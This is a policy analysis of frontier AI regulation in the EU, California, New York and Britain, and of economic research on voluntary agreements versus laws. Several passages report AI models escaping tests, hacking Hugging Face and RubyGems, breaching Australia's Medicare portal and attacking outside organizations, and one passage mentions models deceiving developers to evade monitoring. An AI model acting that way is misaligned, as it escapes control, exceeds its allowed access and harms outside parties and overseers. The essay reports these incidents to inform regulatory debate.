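The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe, wherever it is based. Article 53 requires technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm across the European market. Their developers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.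 California's threshold is ten times higher (DLA Piper, 2025).

Article 55 doesn't tell a company which tests to run or how strong its security should be. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on July 10, 2025, supplies that detail. Under the safety and security chapter, set out by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company agrees to:

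- write a safety framework that defines levels of risk and says which are unacceptable
- assess each model for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control
- continue developing or selling a model only if it judges the risks acceptable
- protect the weights against outside thieves and disloyal insiders
- use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions
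- send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, normally before its release in Europe
- report serious incidents, within two days if they disrupt critical infrastructure and within five if someone steals the weights.

The promise to stop at an unacceptable risk closely follows the Seoul commitments of 2024. Companies still choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the AI Office receives the framework and the model report, so it can question a company's judgment. Companies have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where the summaries help to assess or reduce the risks.

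#### What signing gains a company

Companies must comply with the EU's AI Act, but signing the code of practice is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that signatories can show compliance by following the code, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means, and it cannot be sure in advance that the AI Office will accept them. The Commission also takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

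The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the code in full, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it needs another way to meet the rules on transparency and copyright. Neither Meta nor any major Chinese developer is listed. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The duties in Article 55 apply to any of these companies that offers a model with systemic risk in Europe, whether or not it signed.

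Companies can join at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so a company that tries its own approach and finds it too difficult can still sign.

#### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order companies to fix problems, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. It can also restrict a model's availability in Europe or have it withdrawn. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can evaluate models before they are released. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts only in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

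The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, which took effect on August 10, governs how the office uses these powers. It covers how companies give technical access to a model, how the Commission picks outside experts, and how a company facing a fine can see the file and respond in writing. Anthropic had no comparable procedure when US export controls took its models off the market in June.

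The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office wanted to know how developers prevent humans or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. If a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine.

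In May, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on whether the incident was "serious", and the Act does not make clear how much harm that requires.

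OpenAI and Anthropic also submitted documents to the office about their models' attacks on outside organizations during the summer. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office found these voluntary submissions insufficient and sent formal requests. On October 9, a European Commission panel of scientific advisers held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents.

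On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In its first four months of enforcement, the office had used its power to ask questions but had not announced a fine or restricted a model.

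#### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies this exemption as the legal question in the two cases, because the models escaped while their developers were testing them.

The Commission argues that developers must manage risks throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says there is no clear consensus on this (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market.

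The Commission's case is strongest when a company later sells the model in Europe, because the company then clearly has a duty to assess the model's risks, and an escape during testing is evidence of how well it did so. The case is weakest for a model that is never released, like the internal OpenAI model that breached Australia's Medicare portal. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a planned trial outside the laboratory, which does not describe an escape well.

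Even a successful case might not prevent the next incident. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can respond to a market restriction by saying it has shut the model down and moved to another. He suggested regulators could require developers to restrict a model's internet access until they fix the safety problem.

#### Cost and delay

Companies complain that Europe's rules are expensive to follow, and the rules have also been slow to take effect. The AI Office gained its powers over frontier developers two years after the AI Act entered into force. The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

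Article 55 covers only a small number of developers, and the largest of them had already written safety frameworks for the Seoul commitments. They now pay for extra testing, reports and lawyers, but they did not have to start from nothing. This is less reassuring about costs for a smaller developer that has just crossed the 10²⁵ threshold, since the obligations apply regardless of revenue.

The delay in enforcement is harder to excuse, though the code gave companies a standard to follow in the meantime, and the EU did not postpone the rules for frontier models when it postponed the others. When OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its models had hacked Hugging Face, the AI Office was 12 days away from being able to act. If the EU had only started drafting a law that month, the office would probably have had to wait years to act.

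Staffing may now be the bigger limit on the EU AI Office. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no legal power to compel companies, has more than 100 technical staff. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks the political backing, resources and expertise to act immediately.

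### California and New York make companies keep their own promises

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It requires the largest developers to publish their own safety frameworks and comply with them, whereas the EU wrote a detailed code for companies to follow.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) divides companies into two groups. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. It must publish a basic report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A large frontier developer, with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must also publish the framework and summarize its risk assessments and their results. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers about five to eight large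 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries can cover unreleased models. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and their reports could reveal problems that a company leaves out of its summaries.

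#### One duty from Seoul to Sacramento

The requirement to publish a framework started as one of the Seoul commitments of May 2024, and some signatories never met it.

California's legislators cited this experience when they made the practice compulsory. They wrote in the findings of SB 53 that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice" but that not all of them were reporting consistently or in enough detail. The statute requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework covering ten topics, including risk thresholds, outside assessments and the protection of unreleased model weights. The requirement to protect weights goes back to the White House commitments of 2023.

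If a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test every model for help with biological weapons, then skips the test to beat a competitor, it has broken California law. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. The attorney general does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A separate clause bans misleading statements about whether the company is following its framework.

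SB 53 omits the Seoul rule against developing or deploying a model with risks above the company's thresholds. It requires companies only to describe how they review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. If a company's own framework contains a stopping rule, the attorney general can enforce it, but the company can also delete the rule. As with the FTC's ban on deception, enforcement may lead companies to promise less, but a company that weakens its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

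#### What counts as an incident

SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents more broadly than the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage that Booth describes. They include a loss of control over a model that injures even one person. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

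California's definition still leaves out some serious events. Theft of model weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model, the company would have no duty under this clause to tell California unless the theft led to someone's injury or death. The EU's code requires signatories to report the same theft within five days.

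California's legislators dropped some stronger measures to win over opponents. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, they cut independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to update definitions. The Department of Technology will instead recommend changes every year, starting by January 1, 2027, under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. Only the legislature can adopt those changes, which is a slow way to keep up with the technology.

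#### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the state amended it in early 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large frontier developers will have to publish their frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

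New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, to oversee developers. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the office's costs. The statement names the company's contacts and, for a private company, everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it.

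This resembles a license, but the section does not let the office reject a company because its models are unsafe. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is small for a company with revenue in the billions. The funding may matter more, because the office will not depend entirely on yearly budget negotiations.

#### Enforcement so far

California's attorney general does not appear to have sued any company under SB 53. The first public accusation of a violation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, the nonprofit that had checked companies' Seoul promises, alleged that OpenAI had released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows a weakness of California's approach, since a company writes the rules it must follow and can then cite their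 unclear wording in its defense.

California's fines are also small for the industry. For a company with $20 billion in yearly sales, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, while California's would be $1 million per violation. A frontier developer could treat California's fine as a business expense. It might worry more about a public lawsuit accusing it of lying about safety, especially if it was about to sell shares.

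#### A patchwork of state rules

Companies object that they could face fifty sets of state rules for models they sell everywhere. The problem looks urgent because MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 1,102 AI-related bills in the 2025 session.

But only a dozen of those bills, in nine states, dealt with the kind of AI safety that SB 53 covers. Another 320 were about deepfakes. The two frontier laws have also become more alike. New York adopted much of California's approach before its own law took effect, and a company can use largely the same framework in both states. The laws still differ in their deadlines for incident reports and in New York's filing and fees, and these differences could grow if California changes its definitions after a yearly review.

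Duplicate paperwork is therefore a burden, but so far a modest one for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The objection will become stronger if many more states pass conflicting laws. California accepted the case for uniform rules within its own borders, since SB 53 overrides local rules on catastrophic risk that cities and counties adopted after 2024. Federal preemption would apply the same reasoning to the states.

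### Britain promised a law later

The 2024 election manifesto of Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After the party won, the government said in the July 2024 King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation, that it would seek to establish these rules. That November, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would follow within a year. The bill was to make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the government's testing institute more independence.

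In February 2025, The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration. By June, Kyle was planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, and the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year. Adding copyright made the bill harder to finish, because a narrow law for a few developers now had to wait for a settlement between AI companies and musicians, writers and publishers.

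The UK Parliament had still not passed a frontier AI law by late 2026. The AI Security Institute was able to test GPT-6.2 Astra in November because OpenAI had agreed to it.

#### Dependence on goodwill

A company can stop cooperating with the institute whenever testing becomes inconvenient, and ministers have no legal way to make it continue. A developer with something to hide has the most reason to refuse. Most of the developers that offered access at the Bletchley summit were reportedly slow to provide it.

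Supporters of the British approach can point out that the institute has since gained access to the most capable American models, built tests that companies find useful, and published results that were sometimes unflattering to those companies. Developers have a reason to keep working with a good testing body, and it can change its methods without waiting for Parliament. The small size of the AI Office's evaluation unit suggests that legal powers alone would not have produced the institute's expertise.

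This answer holds only while the companies want to cooperate. In October, the AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were not enough and sent both companies requests they were legally obliged to answer. If the British institute had reached the same conclusion, it could have asked again but could not have required an answer.

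## Do voluntary agreements lead to laws or delay them?

Voluntary agreements can lead to laws or delay them. A company that expects a law may sign an agreement to avoid it, and if this works, the law is delayed or prevented. But an agreement can give legislators a tried set of rules to copy. Economists have studied these effects since the 1990s, mostly in pollution control, where they could measure whether companies that signed up did better than those that did not. AI companies' promises are more recent and much harder to measure.

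### What the threat of a law is worth

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modeled a regulator who offers a polluter a deal. The company can cut its pollution voluntarily, or the regulator will ask the legislature for a law. In its simplest form, the model predicts that the company will accept a level of protection *a* if

C(a) ≤ p × L

Here C(a) is the cost to the company of that level of protection, p is the chance that a law passes if there is no agreement, and L is the cost of complying with that law.

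Suppose that complying with a law would cost an AI company $100 million. If the company thinks the law has a 30 percent chance of passing, it will spend up to $30 million on voluntary measures to avoid it, but only up to $10 million if the chance falls to 10 percent.

If a safeguard costs the same whether it is voluntary or required by law, a company will agree to less protection than the law would require. The government may still accept, because it gets a definite improvement and avoids a long fight in the legislature. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli 1997), the working paper behind the 1998 article, found that a single company and a regulator can always reach a deal that suits both. The more likely a law is, the more protection the deal generally provides. If companies can meet a goal more cheaply by choosing their own methods, a strong enough threat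 of legislation could even produce the level of protection that is best for society, though this isn't guaranteed.

The formula leaves out a company's other reasons to act. Segerson (1998), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches To Food Safety*, adds the sales a company gains from a safer product and the lawsuits it avoids. If these benefits are worth more than a safeguard costs, the company will adopt the safeguard without any threat. An AI developer might likewise pay for an audit because banks prefer to buy from audited companies.

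The formula also assumes that companies keep their promises. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, points out that voluntary agreements are almost never legally binding, so a regulator can punish a company that breaks one only by going back to the legislature. A company may therefore sign with no intention of complying, to postpone the law. Companies that care little about future costs have the most reason to do this. If a company treats a law that would cost it $100 million in a few years as equivalent to a cost of only $60 million today, it will break any promise that costs more than $60 million to keep. Frontier developers may care little about future costs, since a company that expects the next two years to decide who leads the industry has little reason to worry about a law that would apply in 2029.

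In Glachant's model, whether a law protects the public better than a voluntary agreement depends on how much lobbying influences legislators and how patient the company is. Glachant assumes that companies lobby, which weakens the law. A weaker law is also a weaker punishment for breaking an agreement, so heavy lobbying makes both options less effective.

### When companies act before anyone asks

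Companies can act before a regulator makes an offer. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) argues that companies restrain themselves so that citizens will not find it worthwhile to campaign for a law. Campaigns cost time and money, and people have less to gain from one if companies have already fixed part of the problem. Data on toxic chemicals fit this account, because companies cut their releases when growing membership in conservation groups made regulation more likely.

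A voluntary agreement that prevents a law can still leave the public better off. If a campaign for the law would be expensive and might well fail, people may prefer a smaller improvement that is certain. However, the improvement has to last. *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell 2004) treats voluntary action as an investment that a company cannot reverse, like a filter built into a smokestack. An AI company's safety framework is much easier to undo. The company could publish a strict one while a bill is pending and loosen it after the bill has failed, when the bill's supporters would have to start a new campaign.

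The public can also lose when a company regulates itself before negotiating an agreement. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) assumes that a regulator must gather evidence and persuade legislators to get a law passed. Early steps by the company leave less for a law to achieve, so the regulator puts in less effort and the law becomes less likely. The company then has less reason to offer much in the agreement.

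In the earlier example, suppose the company spends $5 million on visible safety measures, and this lowers the chance of a law from 30 to 10 percent. Without an agreement, the company now faces a 10 percent chance of paying $100 million and a 90 percent chance of paying only the $5 million. Its expected cost is $14.5 million, so that is the most it will spend in total under an agreement. Before the company acted, the regulator could have obtained up to $30 million worth of measures.

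In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, early action by companies improves welfare if the regulator can only seek a law and cannot negotiate. It makes no difference if officials can affect how strict a law is but not whether it passes. The pessimistic case, in which the regulator can negotiate and early action lowers welfare, fits Washington fairly well, because the White House negotiates with AI companies and its support or opposition strongly affects a bill's chances.

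#### A stronger threat can backfire

Many economists and officials believe voluntary programs work best under a strong threat of regulation. Segerson (2018) traces this view through the research in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*. Lyon and Maxwell show that the relationship is not always so simple, using a model in which an industry decides how much to do voluntarily and an advocacy group then decides whether to campaign for a law. The table applies their formulas to an illustrative case in which the campaign would cost a tenth of what the law is worth to the group.

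| Chance that the law passes if the group campaigns | What the industry does voluntarily, as a share of what the law would require |
|---|---|
| 10% | Nothing |
| 15% | 33% |
| 50% | Nothing |
| 80% | 88% |

If a group's campaign for a law has a 10 percent chance of succeeding, it is not worth its cost to the group, so the industry can ignore the threat. At 15 percent, a modest voluntary effort by the industry is enough to discourage the group from campaigning. At 50 percent, the industry would have to do 80 percent of what the law requires to prevent a campaign, and it would rather risk the law passing. At 80 percent, the industry will probably have to comply with the law anyway, so it prefers to do slightly less than the law requires voluntarily.

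Companies could therefore cooperate less for a time once an AI bill gains a realistic chance of passing, as they move money from safety measures to lobbying. However, the model treats the industry as a single actor, and AI companies often disagree about regulation.

### Companies that stay out

If a voluntary agreement prevents a law, companies that didn't sign the agreement also benefit, without paying for safeguards. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) illustrates this free-rider problem with two identical companies that each emit 10 units of pollution. The government wants to reduce the total from 20 units to 16 and will impose a tax of $4 per unit if the companies don't do so voluntarily. The table shows each company's profit.

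| | B takes part | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes part** | A 96, B 96 | A 84, B 100 |
| **A stays out** | A 100, B 84 | A 64, B 64 |

If A takes part, B earns more by staying out. A then has to make the whole reduction alone, but it still earns 84, compared with 64 under the tax. The agreement therefore holds even though B free-rides, but the cuts cost more in total than if the companies had shared them. With a stricter target of 12 units, a company acting alone would earn 36, the same as under the tax, so it would have no reason to take part.

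This reassuring result depends on one company's extra effort making up for another's shortfall. If company A cuts four units of pollution, the air is as clean as if A and B had each cut two. AI safety mostly does not work this way. A developer that tests its own model twice as carefully does not make a competitor's untested model any safer, and thieves who want model weights can target whichever company guards them worst. A safety agreement among AI companies therefore needs nearly all of them to join, but the White House accord has only six signatories, none of them Chinese.

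Free riders can also give signatories a reason to support a law. If a company outside the agreement causes a disaster, legislators may impose strict rules on the whole industry, including companies that behaved well. A law that binds competitors would remove the advantage they gain by skipping safeguards. But an American law is hard to enforce against a foreign developer that publishes its model weights and sells nothing in the United States, so the threat of a law gives that developer little reason to join an agreement.

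### What pollution programs achieved

#### The 33/50 program

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started the 33/50 program in 1991. It wrote to ask chief executives to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined. Like the early AI commitments, the program imposed no obligations. Companies did not have to set their own targets and could leave without penalty. The EPA offered participants publicity and certificates.

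According to the EPA, the country met the 50 percent goal in 1994, a year early. But the EPA measured the reductions from 1988, three years before the program began, and releases might have continued to fall without it.

Researchers who tried to isolate the program's effect disagree. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies and adjusted for differences between those that joined and those that did not. They found that participation led to a statistically significant fall in toxic releases between 1991 and 1993. It also reduced companies' current return on investment, which suggests that they took costly action rather than merely signing up. As the theory predicts, the prospect of avoiding legal liability and the costs of mandatory rules gave companies a strong reason to join.

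Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, instead compared individual plants. Their sample had 2,034 plants owned by 197 companies. All the companies had joined, but only some of the plants had made their own commitment to the EPA. Releases fell over the period, but a plant's commitment was not associated with the decline. Vidovic and Khanna conclude that the reductions seem to have happened for other reasons. However, their method would miss the effect of joining if a company's head office joined and ordered every plant to cut its releases, because committed and uncommitted plants would then improve equally.

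*Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) found that releases fell significantly faster among participants than among nonparticipants, though the effect was weaker when measured by company. The program may well have helped, but the estimated effect depends on which plants or companies researchers compare.

#### Responsible Care

The evidence on the chemical industry's own program is less favorable. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and badly damaged the industry's reputation. In 1989 the industry's American trade association introduced Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as pollution prevention. One stated reason was to avoid government intervention, according to Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*.

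The best-known study of the program is King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). It covered about 1,500 chemical companies and found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than the industry as a whole (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King and Lenox conclude that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

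Slow improvement among members does not prove that membership made them worse, because companies with the most serious problems may have had the most to gain from joining. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and a statistical method meant to separate the program's effect from differences between companies that joined and those that did not. Its results were no more favorable to the program, and Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list it among the studies that found self-regulation counterproductive.

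The trade association later replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with outside verification. Andrew King now argues that successful programs have some way to discipline members, such as pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that they also need impartial checks (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

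A broader comparison supports his point about outside checks. Darnall and Sides combined nine studies from 1999 to 2007 and found that nonparticipants outperformed participants in self-monitored programs by 24 percent, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). Darnall blames weak goals and the lack of outside oversight, which lets companies take credit without doing the work. The 2023 White House commitments had both faults, and the 2026 accord mainly addresses the lack of oversight.

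### A voluntary standard that became law

In food safety, the US government made a voluntary practice compulsory. Under Hazard Analysis Critical Control Point (HACCP), a food company identifies the steps at which contamination could enter its product, then monitors and controls them. Segerson notes that some companies had adopted HACCP before the US Department of Agriculture required it in processing plants. The department issued its rule for meat and poultry in 1996.

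The companies that adopted the system first showed that it was practical, and their voluntary standard influenced what the rule required. But they probably did not cause the rule, and an outbreak in 1993 better explains its timing. Contaminated hamburgers from the Jack in the Box restaurant chain killed four children and made hundreds of people ill, which put officials under heavy pressure to act.

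The department also had existing legal authority over meat and poultry plants, whereas Congress would have to pass a new law to turn an AI pledge into a general federal duty.

### The AI record so far

After companies made voluntary AI commitments, new laws followed in some places and bills stalled in others. Factors other than the commitments could explain each outcome.

| Place | Promise | What followed | Another likely cause |
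|---|---|---|---|
| California | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 | A state senator had introduced a stricter bill three months before Seoul |
| European Union | White House and Seoul commitments | Duties for frontier developers from August 2025 | The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021 |
| Canada | Voluntary code, September 2023 | A pending AI bill died in January 2025 | The suspension of Parliament ended all unfinished government bills |
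| Britain | Testing agreements | Ministers delayed a promised bill | They wanted to align with the Trump administration |
| US Congress | White House accord, September 2026 | A senator blocked an AI safety bill the same day | Senate talks had already stalled |

California is the best evidence that voluntary commitments can lead to law, because its legislators cited the companies' safety frameworks and then made them compulsory. As with HACCP, the voluntary practice influenced the law's content, but California might have passed a law anyway. After the governor vetoed the earlier bill in September 2024, its sponsor, Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53. The frameworks may have made SB 53 easier to accept, since the largest companies were already doing much of what it required.

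Evidence that promises crowd out laws is weaker, but there is some. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that AI companies can regulate themselves, though he said this before the companies signed the accord. A politician who opposes regulation for other reasons can also cite a voluntary agreement to justify that position.

Companies often make voluntary commitments because they expect a law, so the order of events doesn't show whether the commitments led to laws or delayed them. If a law follows a commitment, the commitment may have helped it pass, or it may have been a failed attempt to stop a law that was already on its way. If no law follows, the commitment may have prevented one, or none would have passed anyway. Telling these explanations apart would require a comparison with similar places where companies made no commitments, but there are almost none, because the same few developers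 made commitments to many governments at about the same time.

### Where AI differs from pollution control

The pollution models assume that companies prefer no law to any law. In AI, a federal law could save companies money if it overrides state laws. Suppose a developer spends $40 million a year complying with several states' rules, and complying with a federal law that replaced them would cost $30 million a year. The law would save the company $10 million a year, so threatening to pass it would not push the company to adopt voluntary measures. The company might even use its existing promises to argue that a mild federal standard is enough.

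Six AI companies promised outside audits in September 2026, when a federal law looked unlikely. This could still fit the formula. If an auditor costs $5 million a year and a law would cost $500 million a year, even a 1 percent chance of the law justifies the expense. But the companies also had to consider state laws, investors, public anger about their models' hacking incidents, and an administration willing to use export controls against them, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how likely they thought a federal law was.

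The harms from AI are also harder to price than those from pollution. A company can often estimate what a ton of pollution costs to remove, and the damage usually builds up gradually. The worst AI accidents would be rare and extremely destructive, and could cost more than the company responsible can pay. Segerson's food companies lose sales when their own customers get sick, but the victims of a cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer whose model carried it out. Customers' choices alone will therefore give developers too little reason to prevent such attacks.

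Finally, researchers could evaluate the 33/50 program because a separate law required companies to report their toxic releases to a public register, whether or not they had joined the program. The program's supporters relied on this data too. There is no similar public record of how well AI companies test their models or protect their weights. The incident reports that state laws call for could be the start of one, although they cover only serious events.

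## Should near-term threats come before longer-term law?

Almost everyone in the American debate wants quick action against AI-aided cyberattacks. They disagree about whether Congress should write a lasting law at the same time or wait until agreements and executive action have dealt with the immediate danger.

Those who would wait disagree about whether legislation is needed at all. Senator Thom Tillis expects some eventually, after industry has worked out its own rules in "a kind of Manhattan Project". President Trump sees no need for any guardrail except a strong president. An agreement like the White House accord is therefore a first step on Tillis's view, but nothing further might follow it on Trump's.

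### The case for acting on urgent threats first

Attackers are already using AI. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) states that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose more than sevenfold, although some of these attacks may not have involved AI. Vice President JD Vance dismisses fears of a "Skynet" that seizes nuclear weapons but warns that frontier models already pose significant cybersecurity risks, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026).

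A hospital under cyberattack needs help sooner than a new law could provide it, and much of that help does not require one. Order 14409 gave officials 30 days to speed up the cyber defense of federal systems, set up a clearinghouse where government and industry find and fix software flaws, and look for grant money for AI tools that detect them. It also directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

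Legislators may also struggle to write good rules for a technology that changes within months. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. They wrote the Act around the sale of a product, and lawyers now disagree about whether it covers a model that escapes from a test.

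A mistaken law can be hard to repeal. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) quotes Sean Cairncross, who holds that post, as saying that governments that step into this field tend to want to "adjust the dials directly", and that "it is difficult to reverse that". Cairncross thought such intervention would slow innovation "at this point", a phrase that leaves room for a law later. He prefers collaboration with industry, and as evidence that it works, he said that engineering work on detecting incidents like the Hugging Face hack had increased tenfold since July. An increase in engineering work does not show that the models have become safer.

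Vance worries instead about the companies' motives. In IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026), he says their requests for regulation feel like "a bit of a Trojan horse". He did not explain what he thought they would gain, but one possibility is protection from competitors. Unlike most startups, the largest developers already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated approval process. Vance later compared the push to regulate AI with governments' response to COVID-19, according to Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026). He has not rejected a law, however, and wants Congress and the White House to agree on an approach and to "regulate smartly".

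Some outside experts also support the voluntary approach for the time being. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (2026), Kit Conklin argues that the June order lets the government understand and reduce risks without giving up the race with China, and that it strikes the right balance, "at least for now".

The urgent measures only partly match the urgent threat, which weakens this case. The British agency found attackers using cheap open models and illicitly resold access to other models. The White House's testing framework leaves out open models, and the accord has only six signatories. Those companies could catch more resold accounts by monitoring better, but the main defense against the other attacks is to fix vulnerable software. The agency said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. The rise in attacks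 therefore strongly supports spending money on defense immediately, but gives much less support for preferring voluntary rules for developers over binding ones.

### The case for starting on a law now

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, draws the opposite conclusion from the pace of change. 高 reports his warning that AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in the years Congress would need to pass a law. If he is even roughly right, legislators who wait until the danger is obvious will pass a law too late.

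By mid-July 2026 the heads of three leading developers had each published a plan for outside scrutiny of frontier models before release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares them:

- Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model's release from its first day.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wants a US-led international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies. Those that did not comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.
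- Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, wants a standards body that industry funds and the government oversees, like the one that polices American stockbrokers. It would start with voluntary reviews, which could later become a condition for selling a model.

Hassabis's plan also puts voluntary measures first, but it names the body that would make them compulsory. The accord says only that codifying its steps may make sense "over time".

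Without a route to legislation, voluntary measures can weaken before a law replaces them. Anthropic loosened its safety framework and Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order, and neither needed anyone else's permission.

Many of the companies' employees also want the government to prepare early. In July more than 1,200 of them, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed a statement asking the government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary, according to Fortune (2026). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Their reasoning also applies to legal powers, which take a long time to create and are of little use if they arrive after the emergency.

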